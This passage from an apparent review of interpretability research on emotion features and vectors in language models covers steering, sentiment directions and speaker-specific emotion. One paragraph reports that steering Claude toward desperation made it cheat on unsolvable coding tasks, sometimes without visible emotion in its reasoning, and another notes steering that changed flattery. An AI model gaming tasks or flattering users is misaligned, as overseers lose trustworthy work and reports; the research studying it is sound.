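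**Atmospheric** features promote words for a setting or mood. The awe feature promotes "atmospheric" and "feeling", and later layers apparently turn this into a scene of awe. Similar features promote words for things associated with an emotion, such as "festival" and "concert" for excitement, and steering with them doesn't always produce the emotion.

**Suffix-statistical** features promote word endings. Presa and Oliveira suggest that "-lessly" and "-fulness" make the model more likely to produce words common in frightening prose, such as "relentlessly", and that "-fully" and "-edly" do the same for words like "contentedly".

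The division describes the tokens well but explains less about how the features work. Sadness is classed as atmospheric even though its top tokens don't describe an atmosphere, so the category seems to include features with no readable tokens. A naming-gate must also promote words for its emotion, which the horror and satisfaction features don't visibly do.

Word endings can't fully explain these two features either, since both promote "-fully" but one produced horror in every scene and the other satisfaction. Presa and Oliveira also repeated the steering with prompts in French, Spanish and German, generating two scenes per language. If the horror feature works through English word endings, it should fail in these languages, and it failed in all six scenes. But the satisfaction feature worked in all four French and Spanish scenes and failed only in German. The feature for aesthetic appreciation,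 which promotes "vase" and "beauty", also failed in all six. A more direct test would block the horror feature's direct contribution to the logits while leaving its effect on later layers intact. If scenes of horror still appeared, the endings would be a side effect.

The language tests also show how little the judges required. Five of the twelve Llama features produced their target emotion in all eight scenes, including those in English, and three more did so in seven. (The paper's text gives the number that passed all eight as nine, but its results table shows five.) In Gemma, eleven of twelve passed all eight, though the text often switched to English to express the emotion. With the anger feature, Gemma answered prompts in all three foreign languages with loops of "and" and "angry". The judges accepted these loops as anger, and they do name the emotion, but they aren't angry scenes.

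### Coverage of 27 emotions

In 2017 the psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner published a list of 27 emotion categories based on people's reports of their own feelings. Presa and Oliveira took their first twelve emotions from this list. For the other fifteen, they wrote five scenes for each emotion and looked for features that fired on those scenes, then used the logit lens again where this failed. They report finding features for all 27 emotions in Llama and 23 in Gemma.

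For these totals, the judges chose among the fifteen added emotions. Presa and Oliveira also asked a strict and a lenient yes-or-no question. Each total below includes the first twelve emotions, which had already passed.

| Question about the other fifteen emotions | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Does the scene "primarily express" this emotion? | 26 of 27 | 15 of 27 |
| Which of the fifteen emotions fits best? | 27 of 27 | 23 of 27 |
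| Could the scene "plausibly evoke" this emotion? | 25 of 27 | 23 of 27 |

Disgust is the emotion missing in Llama under the strict question. Its best feature got six yes votes out of ten, while the best features for the other emotions got at least eight. Presa and Oliveira count this partial result as coverage. In Gemma, the best disgust feature got one yes vote out of twelve.

Eight more emotions count as found in Gemma when the judges are asked whether a scene "plausibly evokes" an emotion instead of whether it "primarily expresses" it. Presa and Oliveira attribute this to Llama tending to name an emotion while Gemma suggests it through scenery. Llama's scenes use emotion words 1.89 times as often as Gemma's, and for six emotions, including fear and joy, Llama's scenes contain the emotion's name and Gemma's never do. The judges also agreed less on Gemma's scenes under the stricter "primarily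 expresses" question, scoring 0.28 compared with 0.53 under the lenient one, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Besides the lenient question, the retest of Gemma's seven failures used more scenes and six steering strengths instead of the first test's two. In Llama, the features for craving and envy passed the strict question only after Presa and Oliveira raised the strength from 12 to 16. Some of Gemma's apparent gain from the lenient question may therefore come from better steering.

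Asking judges to choose among fifteen emotions has two weaknesses. The list has no "none of these" option, so the judges must name an emotion even when the text conveys very little. At a strength of 1,600, one Gemma feature produces envy words without a coherent scene, and this counts as coverage of envy. The list also leaves out the first twelve emotions, which include some of the closest alternatives, so the judges never have to choose between fear and horror or between joy and excitement.

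### Routes that are not single emotion features

Some of the 27 emotions have no single emotion feature behind them. For joy in Llama, Presa and Oliveira combine the excitement feature with feature 74037, which gives the model a reverent and grateful voice:

x′ = x + 8 d₁/‖d₁‖ + 4.5 d₂/‖d₂‖

Five judges voted on three scenes, and in all fifteen votes they said that the result primarily expressed joy. Presa and Oliveira conclude that joy in Llama may be a composition of simpler features. But they tried five recipes and kept the best. The later choice test also didn't include excitement as an option, so it can't show that the second feature turned excitement into joy. Gemma has a single feature for joy, number 935, which got ten votes out of twelve. It was also the best candidate for adoration, with six votes.

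Other emotions depend on what Presa and Oliveira call self-features. Each model has eleven of these, and steering with one changes the voice in which the model talks about itself. Feature 96419 in Llama strengthens the standard assistant voice, as in "As a language model, I do not". Steering with it also produces disgust, and the resulting scenes passed the choice test. An autobiographical-voice feature produces adoration, and a lyrical-voice feature produces empathic pain, which means feeling another person's suffering. In Gemma, the corresponding assistant-voice feature produces fear, and a feature that inserts foreign words produces disgust.

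These routes show that steering can make the model write about an emotion, but so can asking it for a joyful or disgusted scene, so they are weak evidence that the model has a feature for that emotion. If we count only single features chosen for their emotion and exclude Gemma's incoherent envy result, the choice tests support 23 emotions in Llama and 20 in Gemma.

### How strong the catalogue's evidence is

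Most entries are based on two to seven scenes. A feature that produced its emotion in only 22% of scenes would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in two out of two. The chance would also be 5% for a feature with a 37% success rate tested on three scenes, or a 65% rate tested on seven. Only the Llama features for horror and satisfaction were tested on seven scenes, the number that Presa and Oliveira's own criterion assumes.

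Presa and Oliveira calculate that five judges choosing at random among fifteen emotions would give the target a majority in about 1 scene in 370, and in two scenes in a row about 7 times in a million. This assumes that the judges err independently, but language models tend to interpret text similarly, as the incoherent scenes labelled "confusion" show. If the five always agreed, a random choice would match the target twice in a row once in 225 attempts. Trying eleven self-features for the same emotion would then succeed by luck about 5% of the time, and more often if each were tried at several strengths. Luck still can't explain most of the catalogue, but it could explain an odd match such as the one between disgust and the assistant voice.

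No human checked the judges' answers. The two random controls are also too few to show how often an arbitrary feature would pass, and Presa and Oliveira suggest using about 50.

The Llama SAE comes from the base model, but the experiments use the chat model. This mismatch matters less here than it would in a study of what makes features fire, because the steering takes place in the chat model. It still complicates the comparison with Gemma, whose SAE comes from its chat model.

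The lexical features for anger, calmness, embarrassment and boredom are the most credible, since the words they promote and the scenes they produce express the same emotion. Even for these features, steering shows only that the direction can produce the emotion in text, not that the model uses the feature when it writes about that emotion without steering.

### Steering Qwen and an agent along three dimensions

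Emotion-related features might also affect how well a model works. To test this, Sun, Li and colleagues (*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, 2026) steered Qwen3-8B while it solved problems, wrote stories and responded to harmful requests. They also steered an agent, in which the model plans and carries out a task in several steps. They describe an emotion by its valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control).

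To find the features, Sun and colleagues gave the model pairs of prompts with the same task but different assigned emotions, and compared the activations of an SAE at layer 17. For each dimension they took the 50 features whose activations differed most and kept those that differed consistently. They then steered with each group as a whole, so none of their results concerns a single feature. If uᵢ is the unit-length direction for one group and δᵢ is the chosen level of that dimension, the intervention is

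x′ = x + α‖x‖ Σ (δᵢ/δmax) uᵢ

Multiplying by ‖x‖ keeps the change in proportion to the stream, whose length varies between tasks. (As printed, the paper's formula applies the sign of δ twice, which would make a valence of −3 identical to +3. The two gave different results, so the code presumably doesn't do this.)

The table gives the main changes relative to a neutral setting, with the level at which they occurred.

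| Outcome | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on logic, code and mathematics | +3.4%, positive levels | +4.7% at +3 | up to +14.5%, best level varies by task |
| Risk of unsafe output | −52.7% at −3 | −21.7% at −3 | −68.3% at +6 |
| Agent's overall success | +16.0% at −3 | +16.7% at +3 | +28.0% at +3 |

These are relative changes, which can make small differences look large. In one logic test, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 60.7% at positive valence, a gain of 3.2 points that Sun and colleagues report as 5.6%. On 500 questions, a 3.2-point gain would be about one standard error if the two runs were independent. Sun and colleagues found a similar gain, from 54.5% to 57.1%, in gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They also tested several levels and then looked for the best one, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

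The safety result also has a drawback, because at high dominance the model gave more generic refusals and fewer usable answers.

The agent had a planner, a decider that could reject plans and choose answers, and an executor that mostly called tools. Steering affected the executor least. Steering toward positive dominance produced 79.8% more valid plans than steering toward negative dominance, and slightly negative valence produced 33.2% more than neutral valence. Sun and colleagues interpret these results to mean that confidence helps the agent grasp the whole task and lower valence makes it more careful.

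A control with random features supports part of this account. On a logic benchmark, steering along valence made the success rate vary by 34.1% of its average. The variation fell to 3.4% with random features and to 6.6% with half the features replaced. The selected features therefore do something that random ones don't, but they might represent a style of working that goes with the assigned emotion, such as caution or brevity, rather than the emotion itself. Features found by contrasting non-emotional instructions, such as "be formal" and "be casual", would make a better control.

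Sun and colleagues also measured the emotional tone of stories written under steering, using a trained text analyser. The target and measured values correlated at 0.98 for both valence and arousal and 0.92 for dominance, higher than when they put the emotion in the prompt. The analyser matches human ratings well for valence (0.85) but only moderately for arousal (0.55) and dominance (0.51), so the evidence that the features control tone is strongest for valence.

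### Other searches in open models

Other researchers have looked for groups of features instead of one feature per emotion. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu and colleagues start with up to ten words associated with each of 26 emotions and collect every SAE feature that fires on any of them. For English in Gemma 2 9B, this gives 8,249 features, about half of the SAE, so a feature's inclusion is weak evidence of what it represents. They use matrix factorisation to select 45 of the 986 features for fear and combine them into one steering vector.

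Their steering test is much larger than Presa and Oliveira's. For each of six emotions, they had Gemma and Llama write a sentence about each of 400 neutral words at several steering strengths, then scored the sentences with a separate emotion classifier. In both models, the score for the target emotion rose steadily with steering strength. The test gives better statistical evidence of emotional steering, but it steers with combinations of dozens of features.

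*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (Glover, 2026) reports 310 "emotion-exclusive" features at layer 22 of the Gemma 3 1B chat model. The search used eight emotional texts, covering hope, grief, rage, joy, fear, love, betrayal and awe, and eight neutral ones about subjects such as cooking and the weather. A feature qualified if its activation exceeded 5 on emotional text and stayed below 1 on neutral text.

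This is weak evidence because there are so few texts. A feature for hospitals or for first-person narration would qualify if it fired on the grief passage and on none of the neutral ones. Glover also found that injecting the full emotional pattern gave the same output whichever emotion it came from, so Glover had to keep only the 50 features that set each text apart from the average. The paper wrongly calls Anthropic's 171 emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 "features".

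Much of the newest work on Gemma uses such vectors too. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) builds 171 of them in each of six Gemma 2 models, and cites the work of Presa and Oliveira and that of Shu and colleagues as the Gemma studies that read SAE features instead. Researchers could use the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* to run Presa and Oliveira's search on seven Qwen models as well.

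| Study | Model | How the researchers found the features or vectors | Emotions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presa and Oliveira | Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, chat | Logit lens or contrasting scenes, then token ratings and judged steering | 27 in Llama and 23 in Gemma by all routes; 23 and 20 with single emotion features |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, chat | All features that fire on words associated with an emotion | 26, as large overlapping groups of features |
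| Shu and colleagues | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 | Average activation on texts whose writers reported their emotion, then causal tests | 6, as groups of features |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, checked on gpt-oss-20B | Paired prompts with different assigned emotions | Valence, arousal and dominance, as groups of features |
| Glover | Gemma 3 1B, chat | Eight emotional texts against eight neutral ones | 310 features across 8 emotions, without separate labels |
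| Hollowell | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B, base and chat | Averages over stories about each emotion, with no SAE | 171 emotion vectors |

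## Sentiment, valence and arousal features

Most of the searches described so far were for features of particular emotions. An SAE might also have features for more general properties, such as whether a text is positive or negative, or how pleasant or agitated a state it describes. These properties often go together, but four invented reviews show how they can differ.

| Review | Sentiment | Valence | Arousal | Emotion |
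|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There was a hair in my soup." | Negative | Unpleasant | Moderate | Disgust |
| "The bank charged me twice, then hung up on me." | Negative | Unpleasant | High | Anger |
| "This film terrified me. Five stars." | Positive | Unpleasant | High | Fear |
| "The kettle boils quickly." | Positive | Neutral | Low | None |

A feature that fires on both the soup review and the bank review could represent negative sentiment or unpleasant valence. The film review distinguishes the two because only a feature for unpleasant valence should fire on it. Ordinary reviews rarely allow this test because people mostly dislike what makes them feel bad.

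### The sentiment neuron and the sentiment direction

The best-known early result on sentiment came from a single neuron, found without an SAE. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. A recurrent network is an older design that reads text in order and keeps updating one list of numbers, in this case 4,096 of them, called units. The training used no sentiment labels, yet one unit tracked sentiment so well that a threshold on it classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly. A classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%.

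The unit also affected what the network wrote. When Radford and colleagues held it at 1, the network wrote positive reviews, and when they held it at −1, it wrote negative ones with an occasional positive sentence. Superposition makes such a clean neuron unusual. It probably formed because the training text was reviews, where the reviewer's opinion of the product affects almost every sentence, so a unit for that opinion greatly improves the network's predictions.

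In transformers trained on general text, sentiment seems to be represented by a direction across many neurons. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for this direction in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of small open models. They wrote film reviews from a template, using 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, and applied five methods for finding the direction, including the subtraction of averages used for emotion vectors. In GPT-2 Small, the directions found by the five methods had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

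To test whether the model uses the sentiment direction, the researchers applied activation patching to 460 pairs of positive and negative phrases from human-labelled film reviews, copying only the part of the residual stream that lies along that direction. In Pythia 1.4B, the effect depended heavily on how they had found the direction. A direction found by subtracting averages flipped the model's answer in 17.4% of cases. One found by searching for the greatest effect on the answer flipped it in 53.5%, although the search had used only the template reviews. A random direction flipped it in 0.6%.

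In a separate test, removing the sentiment direction eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy in classifying the reviews. A loss of that size would lower a model's accuracy on a balanced test from 100% to 62%. Removing the direction only at commas caused almost half of the loss. The model apparently collects a clause's sentiment at the punctuation that follows it, so a sentiment feature in an SAE may fire on a comma as well as on words like "awful".

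Tigges and colleagues also looked at 27 negated phrases, such as "never fail" and "don't doubt it". In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the negated word was on the side of the axis expected from the word alone. By the tenth layer, it had crossed to the other side in 21 to 27 of the phrases, depending on the method. When Sofroniew and colleagues compared "feeling" with "not feeling" an emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, negation instead brought the emotion's vector close to zero in the later layers. The difference makes sense, since "not bad" is mild praise, but someone who isn't sad may not be happy either.

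### One sentiment feature or many

The sentiment direction has a positive and a negative end, but an SAE feature's activation can't go below zero. An SAE therefore needs at least two features, with roughly opposite decoder directions, to represent both ends. It is an open question whether it learns one general feature for each end or many narrow ones, such as features for praise of service and disgust at food.

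The sparsity penalty can leave gaps in a general feature. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *SAEBench* as feature absorption. It arises when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Disgust normally implies something negative. If an SAE had complete features for both, a disgusted soup review would activate both and incur the penalty twice. The SAE can avoid the second penalty by including the general negative part in the decoder direction for disgust. Its "negative" feature then fires on everything negative except disgust. Someone reading that feature's top passages would call it a general negative feature and might never notice the gap.

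Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, provide evidence that one direction captures only part of sentiment, though they didn't use an SAE. They had GPT-4o describe 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation, in four tones and for four audiences, with a good and a bad outcome for each event. They then subtracted the model's activations on the negative version of each text from those on the positive version, and averaged the differences to get a shared sentiment direction in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models.

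On held-out events, the average difference had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.98 with this direction, but in individual pairs the direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Both can be true because averaging cancels whatever varies from pair to pair. If a direction accounts for 18% of each difference and the rest is unrelated noise, the average of 132 differences (33 events in four tones) will have a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with it. A high similarity between averages is therefore weak evidence of how much of a single text's sentiment the direction captures.

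The remainder included information about tone and audience. When Du and colleagues steered Llama with the parts related to tone, judges found that the steered text matched the intended tone better in 92.8% of comparisons, and the text kept the requested sentiment in 98.7% of cases. Models therefore probably have both a general sentiment direction and many narrower patterns, such as ones for formal complaints or enthusiastic praise. An SAE could represent these patterns as separate features, but the study didn't test that.

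### Classifying sentiment with a few features

Sparse probing tests how well a few SAE features capture a concept. Karvonen and colleagues use the contrastive method described earlier to pick the k features that best separate positive from negative examples, then fit a simple classifier to their activations. They use k = 1, 2 and 5 but focus on k = 1, because a single feature per concept is easiest to interpret.

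The natural comparison for a single feature is a linear probe, a classifier fitted directly to the residual stream. With plenty of labelled data, one feature can in principle match the probe but not beat it, because the feature's score before the threshold is a weighted sum of the residual stream's values, and a linear probe can use any such sum. With few labelled examples, the feature may do better, since a probe with thousands of weights can overfit.

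The invented figures below show how to interpret three possible results.

| One feature | All SAE features | Plain linear probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 95% | 95% | One feature holds nearly all the usable information about sentiment |
| 75% | 95% | 95% | The information is spread over several features |
| 75% | 82% | 95% | The SAE has lost part of the information |

The result for Radford and colleagues' neuron resembles the first row, with 92.30% accuracy for one unit and 92.88% for all of them. A tie doesn't show what the feature represents, because a feature for unpleasant valence would classify most reviews as well as one for sentiment and fail only on cases like the frightening film. It also doesn't show that the model uses the feature. In the patching test of Tigges and colleagues, the direction from an ordinary linear classifier flipped only 16.8% of answers.

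Dataset difficulty also matters, because a tie means very little on a dataset where every score is high. One table in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) lists nine scores for each dataset. All nine are 0.991 or higher for one dataset, but they range from 0.551 to 0.856 for another.

OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) names sentiment as a feature that a good SAE should contain. It reports tests on 61 classification tasks, using the best single feature for each. SAE features did substantially better than individual dimensions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream. This baseline is weak, because superposition makes individual dimensions poor classifiers. SAEs do less well against stronger baselines, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods outperform SAEs on several tasks in their benchmark.

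These general scores are only indirect evidence about sentiment. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the sparse-probing test in SAEBench uses five datasets, covering attributes such as language and profession. An SAE could get a good average by having clear features for French and nursing, and still split sentiment across many features.

### Valence and arousal in an SAE's emotion space

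*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, by Wu and colleagues, is probably the most detailed study of valence and arousal in SAE features. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) published a journal version, *Decoding and controlling emotion in LLMs through human-aligned representational geometry*. Their "emotion space", described earlier, contains the SAE features that fire on words associated with 26 emotions. They built separate English and Chinese spaces in both Gemma and Llama.

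The words came from a project that asks people for the first three words they think of when they see a cue word. It yielded an average of 290 English and 241 Chinese words per emotion. For each emotion, Wu and colleagues kept up to ten words whose SAE activations were most similar to those of the emotion's name. Their main analyses use layer 9 of Gemma and layer 7 of Llama, both early in the network, because replacing the stream with the SAE's reconstruction did the least damage there.

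A neural network then compressed the SAE activations for the full lists, 9,215 English and 6,780 Chinese words, into a three-dimensional map. Excitement, joy and satisfaction lie near one another on the map, as do anger, anxiety and fear. Each of the three dimensions correlates significantly with human ratings of both valence and arousal.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network that produced the map was given the emotion label of each word. It learned to place joy words together and fear words together, and people rate joy words as more pleasant than fear words. Even if the network had placed the 26 groups at random along one dimension, their positions would typically correlate with their average valence at about 0.2, positively or negatively. With 7,178 rated English words, even a correlation of 0.05 is highly significant in a test that treats every word as independent.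 The size of the correlations is therefore more informative than their significance, but the paper shows the sizes only in a chart.

A second test asks whether the features can predict human ratings of words that the predictor hasn't seen. Wu and colleagues used ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words and compared three sets of features:

- all features in the SAE
- features in both the English and the Chinese emotion space (5,662 in the smaller Gemma SAE)
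- features in neither space (5,850 in the same SAE)

The shared features predicted the ratings about as well as all features together, and clearly better than the features in neither space. When fitted to English ratings, they could also predict Chinese ones, though less accurately. Valence was easier to predict than arousal. The pattern held for both models and across several layers and SAE widths.

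This is decent evidence that information about valence and arousal is concentrated in the features that fire on emotion words, and that much of it is shared between English and Chinese. But the third set excludes every feature that fires on any of up to 520 strongly emotional words, so it was bound to be at a disadvantage. Other features that fire equally often would have been a fairer comparison. The study also doesn't include a plain probe on the residual stream for comparison, so it can't show that the SAE adds anything. And since the predictor combines thousands of features, its success doesn't show that any one of them represents valence.

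The steering results reported earlier concern six named emotions, so they don't test valence or arousal directly. Stronger steering toward one emotion generally lowered the scores for the other emotions and for neutral text, which suggests that the vectors represent more than general pleasantness. Steering required about 40 features per emotion in Gemma but only about four in Llama.

Wu and colleagues also steered Gemma toward the full range of emotions while it answered questions, with mixed results in their examples. Steering toward anger turned praise of a painting into contempt for it. Steering toward confusion made a newly honoured Nobel laureate describe loneliness and pain, which at best match confusion in valence. Steering toward amusement made a frustrated customer disappointed but hopeful. In the last two cases, steering seems to have changed how pleasant the answer was without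 producing the intended emotion. Sun and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-8B, described earlier, are more direct evidence that groups of SAE features can control valence.

### Valence and arousal in averaged vectors

Emotion vectors give stronger correlations with human ratings of valence and arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions along which their 171 emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 vary most. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and the second for 15%. Across the 45 emotions with human ratings, the first correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. The researchers weren't surprised, and expect that a simple word-embedding model, which represents each word as a list of numbers, might show much the same structure. They treat the result as a check that the vectors are sensible.

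*Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* extends the result to Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, where similar axes correlate with human ratings of 44,728 words. Steering along them also changed how often the models refused requests or flattered users. The paper proposes that steering does this by making particular words more or less likely, including words like "sorry" that usually begin a refusal.

*LLM Emotions*, a small project on Gemma 3 1B, shows how easily results from averages can be confused with results from SAEs. The project had the model write two stories for each of 12 emotions without naming the emotion, then trained an SAE with 2,304 features on the stories' 14,252 tokens. It reports that each emotion has its own features, with no overlap, and that the model's activity reproduces the valence and arousal axes.

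The lack of overlap follows from the method. For each pair of emotions, the analysis keeps only the features that fire for one emotion and never for the other, then measures how similar the two patterns are. If feature A fires only for joy, with strength 3, and feature B fires only for sadness, with strength 2, the patterns are (3, 0) and (0, 2), and their similarity is zero. Stories about two different sports would also give zero. When the analysis keeps all the features, the similarity between any two emotions is 0.95 to 0.99.

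The valence and arousal axes come from principal component analysis of 12 vectors, not from the SAE. Each vector is the average of the model's activity over the stories for one emotion. Averaging removes variation within each emotion, so the analysis can find only differences between the 12 averages. The 12 emotions were also chosen to cover valence and arousal evenly, which makes those dimensions likely to appear.

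The match for arousal is still poor. "Excited" scores 92.1 on that axis, but "angry" and "distressed", which were also chosen as high-arousal emotions, score −2.6 and 2.2. Each emotion had only two stories, so the axis may partly reflect what happened in the two stories about excitement. A better test for valence or arousal features in an SAE would compare each feature's activation with human ratings of many ordinary texts not sorted by emotion beforehand.

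## Emotion words, described emotion and the speaker's own emotion

A feature labelled "fear" could track fear vocabulary, such as "fear", "afraid" and "terror", regardless of who uses the words or why. It could track described fear, which the text attributes to someone it describes, with or without a fear word. Or it could track operative fear, the concept of fear that the model uses to produce the current speaker's words. That speaker may be a narrator, a user or the AI assistant, and "operative fear" implies nothing about whether the speaker feels afraid.

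The passages that activate a feature most strongly rarely show whether it tracks emotion words, described emotion or the speaker's own emotion, because the three usually occur together in ordinary text. The sadness feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is one example. To tell which one a feature tracks, researchers have to choose sentences that contain only one or two of the three.

### Sentences that separate the three

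The table gives five invented examples and what an ideal feature of each kind would do by the end of each.

| Test sentence | Vocabulary | Described fear | Operative fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictionary entry: "Fear (noun): an unpleasant emotion caused by a threat." | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| A denial: "She was not afraid." | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| A calm report: "The climber clung to the ledge, shaking, until rescuers reached him at noon." | Silent | Fires | Silent |
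| A frightened caller: "Someone's on the stairs. I live alone. Please stay on the line." | Silent | May fire | Fires |
| An assistant's reply to that caller: "Lock the bedroom door and keep talking to me." | Silent | May fire | Silent |

A calm report about a terrified climber helps separate features for described fear from features for the speaker's own fear, because the climber is afraid and the reporter isn't. A frightened caller's words can't do this alone, since a feature for described fear might also fire when speakers describe their own fear. A statement denying fear needs to be compared with a dictionary entry for "fear". A feature that fires on both probably tracks vocabulary, while one that fires only on the denial may track described fear but ignore the "not".

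The result also depends on the token at which the researcher reads the feature. A transformer processes text from left to right, so the feature's activation at the first word of "Afraid? Not her" can't reflect the denial that follows. A feature for danger would also fire on the sentences about the climber and the caller, so they can't rule out that the feature represents danger.

### Emotions that the text never names

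The most extensive tests of this kind are by Sofroniew and colleagues, who studied emotion vectors rather than SAE features in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, Claude wrote 1,200 one-paragraph stories about a character who feels it, under instructions not to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. The researchers built each vector from these stories by averaging and subtracting, as described earlier, then removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues. A vector's activation on a new text measures how far the residual stream points along it.

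Banning the emotion's name doesn't remove every verbal clue. In one of Claude's stories for "desperate", a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he faces arrest. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) points out that the story contains many words that often occur near "desperate" in ordinary text. The paper repeated the procedure with static word vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every sentence. Averages of these vectors could also identify a story's emotion, even on new topics and with the name banned. Directions built from whole stories scored only 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the vectors for the emotion words alone in AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

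A model can recognise the emotion of a story from words that often appear near the emotion's name, so recognising it is weak evidence that the model represents more than vocabulary. Stronger tests keep the words almost the same. For example, "Ana is afraid but Ben is calm" and "Ana is calm but Ben is afraid" have the same average word vector, so any method that distinguishes them must use word order.

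Sofroniew and colleagues began with an easier test. They wrote twelve user messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one from someone whose phone is dying while a burglar tries to get in. They measured the emotion vectors at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The expected vector generally stood out for each message, though some messages contain strong hints, such as "I feel terrible" in the one for guilt and "grateful" in the one for love.

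The "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages, including the one about the burglar. That user expresses no love, but the assistant is about to write a sympathetic reply, so the vectors at this token may reflect the reply as much as the user's emotional state.

### A Tylenol dose, a denial and two people

A stricter test changes only the dose in a prompt where a user reports taking Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. As the dose rises to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector becomes less active. This would be hard to explain with static word vectors, because the rest of the sentence stays the same.

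In a second version, the user's mood doesn't match the danger. The user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for help getting more. In early layers, the dose doesn't systematically affect how active the "terrified" vector is. In later layers, the vector is more active for the larger dose, first on the user's words and then, most strongly, at the colon before the reply.

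No single category in the table above explains all of this result. Vocabulary can't explain it, and neither can described fear, since the only person in the text is cheerful. Operative fear could explain the peak at the colon, where the assistant is about to respond to an overdose, but it can't explain the rise on the user's words, because the speaker there is the cheerful user. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute that rise to the model's assessment of the situation. The vector may respond to danger directly, or the model may already be preparing its reply.

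The result of the denial test depends on the layer. In the later layers, "not feeling" an emotion brings its vector close to zero, but in the early layers the emotion word activates the vector even when the sentence negates it. The same vector can therefore behave like a word detector early in the network and like something more abstract later. This matters for SAE research because each SAE covers one layer. Wu and colleagues used layers 7 and 9 for their main analyses, where a feature that fires on "afraid" might well fire on "not afraid" too.

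To test described emotion, the researchers wrote 16 passages in which two people have different emotions, each followed by a sentence that mentions both people again. In one passage, when the text refers back to a calm friend as "her", the "calm" vector rises in the later layers and the vector for the other person's emotion stays low. The model apparently stores each person's emotion and retrieves it when that person is mentioned again. A representation of vocabulary alone couldn't distinguish the two people, because both emotion words appear earlier in the passage.

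### The present speaker and the other speaker

In most conversations the assistant's tone matches the user's, so an emotion vector active at the start of a reply might represent either the user's emotion or the assistant's. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages for which the two should differ, such as one from a user who has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. The vectors' activations at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with their activations at the colon before the reply.

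The researchers then let Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply. Activations at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the average over the reply, compared with 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's message. One would expect this if the vectors at the colon represent the assistant's operative emotion. But they measured the reply with the same vectors, so part of the match could come from a plan to use particular words, such as "concerned".

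Steering gives some evidence against this purely verbal explanation. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude coding tasks that it couldn't complete honestly and added the "desperate" vector while it worked. They report that Claude cheated more often, sometimes with no visible emotion in its reasoning. If the vector only made desperate words more likely, one would expect to see those words in its reasoning.

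In a larger experiment, researchers looked for separate representations of each speaker's emotion in a conversation. A model wrote dialogues between a human and an AI assistant in which each speaker had a randomly assigned emotion. For anger, the researchers built one vector from the assistant's words when the assistant was angry and one from the human's words when the human was angry. They built two more from each speaker's words when the other was angry.

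The vectors for the present speaker's anger were very similar whether the speaker was the human or the assistant, and so were the vectors for the other party's anger. But the present-speaker vectors were almost at right angles to the other-party vectors. The pattern held across emotions, and replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names gave much the same vectors. The model therefore seems to represent the present speaker's emotion separately from the other party's, with no special set of vectors for the assistant. The researchers can't rule out that such a set exists and their method missed it.

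Adding the vector for the other speaker's fear after a plain greeting made Claude offer reassurance, and adding the vector for the other speaker's anger made it apologise. The vector for the other speaker's surprise produced a result that didn't make sense, a welcome to a luxury car dealership. The other-speaker vector for anger is also closest to the present-speaker vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.36.

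Part of this could follow from how the vectors were built. The vector for the other party's anger is an average over the words of someone answering an angry person, who often apologises. Averaging can't separate recognising anger from responding to it, but an SAE might if it learned a feature for each.

The original vectors, built from stories, are closer to the present-speaker vectors than to the other-speaker ones. Many of the stories are in the third person, so this blurs the line between described and operative emotion. The model represents a character's fear, as described by a narrator, in much the same way as the fear of someone speaking in a dialogue. This is possibly because both help to predict the next words, since a character's fear affects what the narrator will write about next, just as a speaker's fear affects what the speaker will say. The match is incomplete, with an average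 correlation of 0.65 between the story vector and the present-speaker vector for an emotion across about 6,300 transcripts. On the twelve messages that imply an emotion, the agreement was much weaker for "calm" and "loving".

### The search for a lasting emotional state

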